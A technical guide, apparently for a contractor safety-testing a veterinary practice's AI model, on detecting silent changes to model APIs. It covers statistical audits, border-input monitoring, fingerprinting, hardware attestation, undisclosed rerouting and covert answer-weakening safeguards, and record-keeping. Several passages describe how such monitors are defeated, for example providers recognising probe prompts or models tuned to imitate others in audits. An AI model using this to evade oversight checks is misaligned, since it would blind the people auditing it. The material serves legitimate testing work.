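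OpenAI's snapshots may have been steadier than the field suggests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 19 OpenAI endpoints every hour for part of 2025 with a method that can detect very small changes to a model. They found no changes on any of them, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they cover different months and the 2025 study used a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Still, the result makes it plausible that most of the 129 values for that snapshot came from minor variations in how OpenAI served one model. The name was still unstable under a strict reading of referential stability, which counts the serving software as part of the configuration.

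The question is coming to matter less in practice because OpenAI has deprecated the field and leaves it out of its newer Responses API. Customers who want to know whether a model has changed will mostly have to infer this from its answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a standard way to make this check. The tester picks some prompts and collects several answers to each from the endpoint, then the same number from a reference, such as a copy of the open weights running on the tester's own machine. If the two sources are the same, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

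To measure resemblance, the test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count is a simple example of a string kernel, written $k(y,y')$. With $P$ for the reference and $Q$ for the endpoint, the distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y').$$

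The measure adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It is zero if the sources are the same.

Suppose the reference answers one prompt with "Ring the vet" and "Ring the surgery", and the endpoint answers with "Call the vet" and "Call a vet". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The estimated distance is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$.

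To judge whether a distance of 2 is large, the test shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, and the other two ways both give −1. The true grouping gives the largest distance, so the p-value is 1/3, which is far too high to conclude anything. With hundreds of answers there are many more possible groupings, so the software tries perhaps 1,000 at random. If only a handful give a distance as large as the true grouping does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

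Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, its median detection rate was 77.4%. It rarely detected a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but when it compared characters instead of tokens, it detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

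Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, run by nine companies and serving four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its copy of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. These results are more than two years old, so they don't show which hosts serve Meta's models unaltered today.

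The contractor cannot run the weights of a closed model like Gemini, so it has to compare the endpoint's current answers with earlier ones. It should save a few hundred answers on the day of the safety test.

### Newer audits of hosts

The newest public audit of many hosts is Token Arena, which Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, launched in May 2026. Every week it sends 1,024 fixed prompts to each endpoint and compares the probabilities of the tokens in the answers with those from a reference endpoint. The result is a fidelity score,

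$$F = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}}{Z}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and $Z$ is a scaling constant. Token Arena labels an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 up to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

Token Arena scored 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by comparing them with a reference endpoint. The 13 it classed as 16-bit averaged 99.7. The other six, which used 8-bit numbers or had names like "Turbo", averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on a competition mathematics test. The hosts had labelled those six endpoints themselves, so the result shows that the score can separate known groups. It does not show that the score has detected undisclosed quantization, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The reference was also run by a host, Cerebras, and a fault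 there would lower the other hosts' scores.

Honest providers also differ from each other, which is a harder problem for all these audits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found differences in 14. If nearly every pair differs, a difference is weak evidence that a provider is cheating.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to allow for legitimate differences in how hosts run a model. The test runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each of the host's answers would be under it. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, such as one caused by a different temperature, and counts the answers that remain extremely improbable. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the real model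 under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. When a host secretly sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, API-TAIL caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same configurations, never caught a 10% substitution. Neither did an adapted version of the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where each answer ranks among answers generated locally. API-TAIL also struggled when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release.

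API-TAIL can miss changes that matter for safety testing. With short answers, it almost never flagged hosts running 4-bit copies of a model, although such copies can refuse differently. It flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues exclude that host from their count of false alarms, but a safety tester would want to know about it, since a system prompt can change a refusal rate substantially.

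Buyers who go through unofficial resellers face larger differences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models in places where the developers don't sell it. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. It tested 24 endpoints at three services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Compared with the official models, some resellers' models scored lower for harmfulness and others nearly twice as high. A published jailbreak tested through a reseller may therefore work there but fail on the real model, or the reverse.

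### What each method needs and what defeats it

All the methods so far except Token Arena's need only the text of the answers, which makes them widely usable. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found them unreliable against subtle substitution. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and never reliably its size or precision. When 20% of a host's answers came from an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. Cai and colleagues also compared hosts with a local copy on 100 prompts, always taking the most probable token, and the answers never matched exactly. They concluded that no software-only method was robust against a determined provider. API-TAIL has since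 improved detection of partial substitution for open models, but it was tested only with ordinary substitute models, not with any that a host had trained to avoid detection.

Token probabilities carry much more information than text. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. On small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

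Over four months the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) get much of the same sensitivity from text. They use "border inputs", prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the response, like "Sorry" and "Sure" in the earlier example. At temperature 0, the unchanged model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other because of rounding. After a tiny change to the weights, it gives only one of them.

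The researchers looked for border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that got more than one answer. They found at least one on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial set up earlier, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

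Behavioural fingerprinting tries to identify which model is answering. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, asks an endpoint for random digits or coin tosses, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. It can also estimate what share of requests a host sends elsewhere. Suppose 5% of the real model's answers look odd, 65% of the substitute's do, and 23% of the host's do. The estimated share is

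$$\frac{0.23 - 0.05}{0.65 - 0.05} = 0.30.$$

This is the same algebra that corrected for a grader's mistakes. If the host substitutes a model that isn't in the tester's library, IRIS can only give a lower limit instead of an estimate. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in such audits.

With hardware attestation, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware whose contents the provider can't alter unnoticed. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the software and weights inside, and each answer carries a signature tied to that hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the system it tested, customers can check whether the answers they receive come from the same system.

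Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. That seems acceptable, so the main obstacle is getting providers to offer attestation. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed part, so a provider can change a system prompt or filter that runs outside it without changing the hash.

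| Method | What the tester needs | Published cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and reference answers | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Replacing only some answers; honest differences between hosts |
| API-TAIL | Text, the open weights and a GPU | Under $0.16 in API charges, plus 2–8 minutes of GPU time | Close relatives of the model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | A provider that withholds them or recognises the probe |
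| Border inputs | Text, with a visible first word | $0.52 a year, hourly | A provider that recognises the probes |
| IRIS | Text, and a library of known models | Varies; calculated before each audit | A model trained to imitate another |
| Attestation | The provider's cooperation | About 3% less output under load | Changes outside the sealed part; a provider that controls the whole attestation system |

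### Whether a detected change matters for safety

None of these methods was designed to measure refusals. Border inputs are useful because they react to tiny changes, but this also means an alarm may matter very little. A provider could move to new chips and change the output for every border input the contractor is watching, while the assistant still refuses the same requests. In the 2024 audit, even the link between a host's distance from the reference and its accuracy on programming tasks was only moderate ($R^2 = 0.39$). Token Arena includes a probe for differences in refusals, but Gao, Wang and Yu report no results from it. So nobody yet knows whether a host with a fidelity score of 92 refuses fewer harmful requests than one with 99.7. Sending the same few hundred safety prompts to all 19 gpt-oss-120b endpoints would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

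A monitor can also miss a change in safeguards, and this error is easy to overlook because it raises no alarm. The letter "x", random digits and sentences from Wikipedia never trigger a content filter. If Google changed a filter default or Cloudflare replaced its guard model, every border input would give the same answers as before, even if the assistant began answering questions that it used to block.

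A check with border inputs is still useful as an alarm, because new weights can change refusals without affecting the quality of the answers, and a team may not notice this in ordinary use. A full safety test costs too much to run every day, but this check costs almost nothing and can show when to run the full test early. The team has to run safety prompts alongside it, because no other part of the monitoring tests the filters.

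### A monitoring schedule for the practice

The contractor could set up the following checks, assuming that the practice's model has at least five usable border inputs.

| How often | What to send | Where | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Five border inputs, ten times each | Straight to the model | A usual first word disappears or a new one appears, and the same happens on a rerun |
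| Daily | Three prompts that the guard model should block | The practice's website | Any of them gets through |
| Weekly | 200 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones | The practice's website | Newly unsafe answers outnumber newly safe ones by eight or more, or refusals of harmless prompts jump |
| When the provider announces a change | The full safety test | The practice's website | The results differ by more than the usual variation |

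Using both checks helps to locate a change. If responses to the border inputs change but the blocked prompts are still blocked, the model or its serving software has probably changed. If a blocked prompt gets through while responses to the border inputs stay the same, the contractor should look at the filters first.

A provider that recognises the test prompts could handle them differently from other prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a public set of prompts, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the tester replaces from time to time. If results stay steady on the public prompts but shift on the private ones, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. Keeping two sets is probably excessive for a veterinary practice, but a regulator should do it.

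Even a small false-alarm rate adds up when the check runs every day. Suppose each border input has two equally likely first words. The chance that ten answers all begin with the same word is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%. With five inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% a day, or three or four a year. If the contractor reruns a failed check a few hours later and investigates only if it fails again, the chance falls to about 0.01% a day, or one false alarm in nearly 30 years.

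Sending each input only three times would be much worse. All three answers to an input would be the same word 25% of the time, and this would happen for at least one of the five inputs on 76% of days. The 2026 study used three answers per input, but it averaged the results over five inputs and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

The calculation also assumes the ties are close to even. If one word appears 80% of the time, the other word will be absent from about 11% of ten-answer samples. The contractor should therefore collect about 50 answers to each candidate input at the start and keep the inputs closest to an even split. Counting the alarms in the first few weeks will show whether the actual alarm rate is close to the calculated one.

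In the unchanged rerun described earlier, 17 of 400 verdicts changed, so the contractor should expect eight or nine of the 200 verdicts in the weekly check to change even if the provider has changed nothing. If each change is equally likely to go either way, newly unsafe answers will outnumber newly safe ones by eight or more in about 0.5% of weeks, or roughly once in three or four years. Keeping false alarms this rare makes the check less sensitive. A real increase of 4 percentage points in unsafe answers, about the effect of the friendlier system prompt, would trigger the alarm only a little more than half the time in any one week.

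If the border inputs raise an alarm and the rerun confirms it, the contractor should run the full safety test without waiting for the weekly check. If the results show no difference beyond the usual variation, the contractor can save new reference answers, note the date of the change and carry on.

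## Detecting when a safeguard has rerouted or weakened an answer

The daily and weekly checks look for changes in the service as a whole, but a safeguard can also change the answer to a single question while the rest of the service stays the same. Suppose the practice moves its assistant to a model with a filter for dangerous biology, and a client asks whether their parrot's infection could spread to people. If the question triggers the filter, the client might get a refusal, an answer from another model, or a deliberately weaker answer from the same model. The provider might not tell anyone.

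| What the safeguard does | What the client gets | Effect on a test score | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | A notice instead of an answer | More refusals and fewer useful answers | A refusal, often with a reason |
| Hands over visibly | Another model's answer, with a notice | A mixture of two models' results, which the tester can separate | Both models' names |
| Hands over without notice | Another model's answer | The same mixture, which the tester credits to one model | At best, a different model name in a field few people read |
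| Weakens the answer without notice | A worse answer from the same model | The model looks less able than it is | A normal answer from the requested model |

Hidden weakening is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A tester measuring how much a model could help a criminal might receive weakened answers and conclude that the model couldn't help much. That conclusion would hold only while the safeguard stayed in place and kept catching such requests.

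### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

At launch, Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on Fable's answers (distillation). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But it had set the classifiers to be cautious, and most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8. If a veterinary practice chose Fable in June, Opus 4.8 might have answered many of its questions.

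*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording on requests about developing leading AI models. Fable itself would still answer them, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt or the model's workings, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

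This measure did not silently hand requests over to Opus, though the two are easy to confuse. The original card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model," so a tester who searched the logs for another model's name would have found nothing.

The 0.03% figure is also a poor measure of how much the safeguard affected individual organisations. If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they used Fable more than average, the percentage would have been lower. The safeguard could have affected a large part of a model-building laboratory's work with Fable, even though most customers would never have encountered it.

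Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. Requests about developing leading AI models would now be visibly rerouted to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps, and developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason.

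The system card's section on safeguards now describes the new arrangement. The changelog at the front records the edits, and a later section on the model's welfare still discusses the original version. Anthropic announced that the change would roll out "starting this week", but didn't specify the day or hour it would reach each user. Tests of Fable on AI development from those first days may therefore include weakened answers, and the saved responses don't show which ones.

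### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic argued that the safeguard should be hidden because people can probe a visible one. An attacker learns from each notice that a particular wording failed, and can keep rewording the request until the notices stop. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to react to a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Attackers learn less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces Anthropic's statement and largely accepts this reasoning about attackers, but thinks hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake.

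The objection to weakening answers without notice is that users can no longer interpret them. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to speed up a training program, and its changes make no difference. The idea may have been poor, Fable may have made a mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened its work. Without a notice, the researcher can't tell which. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that visibly reroutes requests, as it did for biology. Anthropic then adopted that approach.

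A hidden safeguard can also make people doubt answers it never affected. Mowshowitz compares two hypothetical cases. In one, a hidden safeguard is triggered by 0.03% of requests, but users worry about 3% of their requests. In the other, a visible safeguard moves 0.3% of requests to Opus. Mowshowitz argues that the second is much less disruptive, even though the safeguard is triggered ten times as often, because everyone knows when it has happened and Opus is still a good model.

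In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already limits its models in ways users can't see, since training makes a model avoid some subjects. But these trained limits are part of the weights and are present in every test. A safeguard that is triggered only by some requests can weaken one answer and leave the next unchanged, so results from one set of prompts are a less reliable guide to results from another.

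When Anthropic reversed course, it said visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Visible safeguards are still better for anyone running a test, because a tester can count unnecessary refusals and handovers and leave them out of a score, but can't remove weakened answers without knowing which they are.

Visible safeguards may also produce fewer false positives now than they did in June. As of September 2026, Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists AI development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives". Anthropic gives no number, and the low volume could partly reflect how few people make such requests. Still, the listing suggests that visible safeguards could be made more accurate after launch.

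### Rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional subject, the router could send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the router worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

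Users who don't ask aren't told that a different model has taken over. Asking may not reveal the switch either, because the router works message by message and could send the question "Which model are you?" to a different model from the one that handled the message the user is asking about. A transcript of a conversation about distress might contain answers from two models without showing where the model changed.

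The model that received rerouted conversations also changed within weeks. On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI (2025) then described sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than a reasoning model, if the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. These changes may well have helped people, but a researcher who tested ChatGPT on such conversations in September and again in late October could have been testing two different models.

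OpenAI later used rerouting in Codex, its programming tool. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, OpenAI warned that it might automatically send requests with a raised cybersecurity risk to an older model, GPT-5.2. A week later, a user reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that Codex had become slower during the afternoon and "got very different feeling". The user switched on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's `model` field, although they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. This is one person's account and doesn't establish why the switch happened.

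Codex's developers have since added a notification called `model/rerouted` for when a different model handles a request. They explain in the note accompanying the code, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, that they kept it general so it could also cover things like capacity planning. A tester who sees the notification therefore knows that the model changed, but shouldn't assume that a safeguard caused it.

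With GPT-5.6, Codex can instead show a message that a request needs additional safety checks, and the user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to all its requests to two of the GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject.

If a tester sends 300 harmful cybersecurity prompts and then 100 harmless ones, the history of harmful prompts may trigger extra checks on the harmless ones that an ordinary customer wouldn't face. Sending the prompts in random order won't prevent the checks, but it stops them from falling mainly on one group.

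### When the account determines the safeguard

Two customers can send the same request to the same model on the same day and get different safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find weaknesses in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. In February 2026, OpenAI therefore started a program that relaxes some safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The program now has two main levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as testing whether an attack succeeds.

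What each level changes depends on the model. These examples come from OpenAI's guide to the program:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
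| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A security company with Daybreak Blue would get more refusals after upgrading from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, and might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had trained the new model to be more cautious.

The default has also changed for requests to OpenAI's Responses API that omit the setting `access_programs.cyber`. With earlier models, OpenAI applies the highest level available to the customer, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it applies standard safeguards. Testers should therefore include the setting in every request, using `standard` to measure what ordinary customers get. They can't rely on the answers to reveal a mistake, because OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on.

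OpenAI prohibits customers from using Daybreak in customer-facing applications, so results with it switched on don't apply to public products. An auditor who happens to use an approved account could measure a refusal rate that the public wouldn't experience.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares models on requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6-Cyber further training, so the whole jump can't be attributed to the account. The 1.5% and 2.0% results both come from Sol, and the small difference suggests that its trained refusals stopped nearly all of these requests even without the outer safeguards. Blue could make a bigger difference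 for ordinary defensive work, which Sol is more willing to do.

What a model name refers to can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes an alias for approved customers, `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`, which pointed by default to GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the target of such an alias can change and "depends on your approved access". In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a claim about that name has to specify which customers and dates it covers.

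Anthropic instead gives its two configurations different names, and did so again with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November pair as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The separate names make the difference easier to notice, but the name "Mythos" may not be enough to tell which safeguards apply either. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to lift the cybersecurity safeguards for some Mythos 5 users and the biology and chemistry safeguards for others.

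The June models' test results depended heavily on the configuration. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of skills like exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 when its classifiers passed the requests to that model. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic had the classifiers block requests instead, and Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic states in the system card which version it used for each test, and anyone quoting a score should include that detail.

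### Fields that reveal a refusal or a handover

Anthropic's apps show a notice when another model takes over. A program using the API has to check the response for the equivalent information. The API doesn't hand blocked requests to another model by default, but developers can turn this on.

| Provider and event | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: refusal | `stop_reason` is `refusal`; `stop_details.category` gives the policy area, if there is one |
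| Anthropic: another model answered | A `fallback_message` entry in `usage.iterations`, and a `stop_reason` other than `refusal` |
| Anthropic: the point of the handover | A `fallback` block in the answer, naming both models |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity block | The error code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive partway through a streamed answer |
| OpenAI: a different model in Codex | The `model/rerouted` notification, or an unexpected name in the logged `model` field |
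| OpenAI: the model itself declines | An ordinary response whose text contains the refusal |

Anthropic returns refusals with the success code 200 and often without any text, so an evaluation framework that reads only the text may treat a refusal as a missing answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model itself have the same `stop_reason`. The `category` field can help show what happened because it identifies the classifier, though it can be empty.

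Checking only for the `fallback` block misses some answers from the fallback model. After one request in a conversation falls back, Anthropic remembers the choice for about an hour and can send later turns straight to the fallback model. If the parrot question triggers the biology classifier, for example, the client's next question, about opening hours, may also go to the fallback model. These later turns contain no `fallback` block, because no model refused them, but they still have the entry in `usage.iterations`, which makes it the safer field to check.

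Streaming also affects the content of the answer. If a classifier is triggered partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already sent, so the client receives one answer written by two models. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the second model starts from the beginning. A test should therefore use the same mode as the product.

In June, Anthropic's guide told developers to name up to three fallback models themselves. The current API also accepts `"default"`, which lets Anthropic choose a model for each category of refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish these choices for each model and can change them, so the same request may later use a different fallback model, as it could with a model alias. Developers can avoid this by naming the fallback model in the request.

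If the named fallback model is too busy or the customer has reached their usage limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal and may recommend a model to try. The refusal rate can therefore rise at busy times even though the classifier flags the same requests. A tester who sends hundreds of prompts at once could cause this unintentionally.

OpenAI's blocks can also outlast the request that caused them. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to certain models and return `cyber_policy` errors. A test framework that counts errors as refusals would then record every remaining prompt as refused and overstate the model's safety. If the customer labels each end user with a `safety_identifier`, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned instead of the whole organisation. A company that runs safety tests on the same account as its product should therefore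 give the test traffic its own identifier.

### A test in which 5% of answers come from another model

Suppose the contractor sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model with visible fallback switched on. The fields show that the main model handled 950 and the fallback model handled 50. The grader finds 38 unsafe answers from the main model and 12 from the fallback model.

| How the contractor treats the 50 prompts | Unsafe answers | Prompts counted | Unsafe rate |
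|---|---|---|---|
| Include the fallback model's answers | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Leave those prompts out | 38 | 950 | 4.0% |
| Switch fallback off, so that all 50 end in refusals | 38 | 1,000 | 3.8% |

The practice should judge its assistant by the 5.0% figure, because it describes what people using this service would get. The 4.0% figure describes the main model on the prompts it was allowed to handle. The last row assumes that the main model's other verdicts stay the same.

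None of these figures is the main model's own unsafe rate on all 1,000 prompts, because nobody knows how it would have answered the 50 that the classifier picked. Those 50 were the prompts that looked most dangerous, not a random sample. The main model's rate would have been between 3.8% (38 out of 1,000), if it had answered all 50 safely, and 8.8% (88 out of 1,000), if it had answered them all unsafely. The contractor can't narrow that range without access to the model with its safeguards lifted.

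For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the fallback model is worse. Its unsafe rate was 24%, compared with 4.0% for the main model, but it received harder prompts. To compare the two fairly, the contractor would have to send the same prompts to both.

A fallback model that answers only 5% of a test's prompts can still answer most of the prompts on one subject. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 prompts concern biology, and the classifier sent 45 of those to the fallback model. The biology score would then mostly reflect the fallback model's answers. The contractor should therefore report the fallback share for each subject as well as the total.

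The share can also change over time. If the provider improves the classifier so that it catches 20 of these prompts instead of 50, the main model answers the other 30. Although neither model has changed, the overall unsafe rate could rise by up to 3 percentage points if the main model answered all 30 unsafely and the fallback model had answered them all safely. The rate could fall by at most 1.2 points, because the fallback model gave only 12 unsafe answers.

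A clear report would read: "The service gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of 1,000 prompts. A fallback model handled 50 of them. The main model answered the other 950, and 4.0% of those answers were unsafe." If the service had not disclosed the handover, the contractor would have had only the 5.0% figure and attributed it all to the main model.

### Looking for a weakened answer

Response fields don't help when a provider weakens answers without notice, so a tester has to look for a pattern in the results. Suppose a new model solves 85 of 100 ordinary programming tasks, up from 70 for the previous model, but only 55 of 100 tasks about training AI models, down from 66. The drop is worth investigating because it occurred in a sensitive area while the model improved in general.

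The pattern wouldn't prove that a safeguard was responsible. The new model's training might have covered that area less well, or the tasks might suit the old model's habits. A much better test would be to send the same tasks to the same weights with the safeguard on and off. The provider or a partner with access to both configurations can do this, but an ordinary customer usually can't.

The border inputs from the monitoring schedule wouldn't help either, since they don't trigger safeguards. In the Fable case, outsiders learned of the hidden measure from a passage in a 319-page system card on release day. A customer who needs to rule out hidden weakening should ask the provider in writing whether any safeguard can alter an answer without a notice or a response field that discloses the change.

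## Keeping records that tie a result to a configuration

A provider may send a written answer about its safeguards, or report a fault, weeks after a safety test. The contractor then has to decide whether this affects a result already on file. To do that, the contractor needs to know what the test sent and when, which model and filters handled it, and how the grader reached its verdicts. Someone else should also be able to send the same requests again.

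The requested model name identifies very little of the configuration, not even which model answered. A Codex user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex could tell that GPT-5.2 was answering only because a detailed log also recorded the model name returned.

### A record for a test and for a live request

Suppose the contractor has now written the filter thresholds and a temperature into the practice's code. On 2 December 2026 the contractor runs a safety test through the website, and that afternoon a client asks about their dog's sedative. The table shows the records for the test and the client's question. "Set" means the practice's software sent or chose the value, "returned" means the value came back with the response, and "looked up" means the contractor read it in an account or a provider's documentation.

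| Field | Safety test | Client's question |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 09:00:04 to 09:21:37, and a time for each answer | 14:07:31 |
| Requested model | gemini-3.8-flash (set) | gemini-3.8-flash (set) |
| Returned model | gemini-3.8-flash for all 400 answers (returned) | gemini-3.8-flash (returned) |
| Provider and region | Gemini API through Cloudflare (set); region unknown | The same |
| System prompt | Version of 2 November, hash 4be1… (set) | The same |
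| Google's adjustable filters | Off in all five categories (set) | The same |
| Guard model | Llama Guard 3 8B (looked up 1 December) | The same |
| Guard rules | Block self-harm, flag specialised advice (looked up 2 December) | The same |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 (set); seed not set | The same |
| Software | Application commit 7c2e91a; package list, hash 81d0… (set) | The same |
| Refusals, blocks and fallbacks | 352 refusals, 18 blocks, no fallbacks (returned) | Flagged as specialised advice, not blocked (returned) |
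| Grader | GPT-6 Luna, instructions version 3, temperature 0, reasoning off (set) | None |
| Request IDs | One set for each answer (returned) | One from Google, one from Cloudflare (returned) |
| Text | Prompts, answers and verdicts, kept indefinitely | Question and answer, deleted after 30 days |

The labels help when an entry turns out to be wrong. If Cloudflare replaced Llama Guard on 30 November and updated its web page a week later, this record names the wrong guard model. A reader can tell from the label that the name came from documentation and that no response confirmed it.

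The record should list the returned model, the time and any fallback with each answer, because a provider can switch models halfway through a test. It can list the settings that the contractor controls once at the top, as long as nobody changes them during the run.

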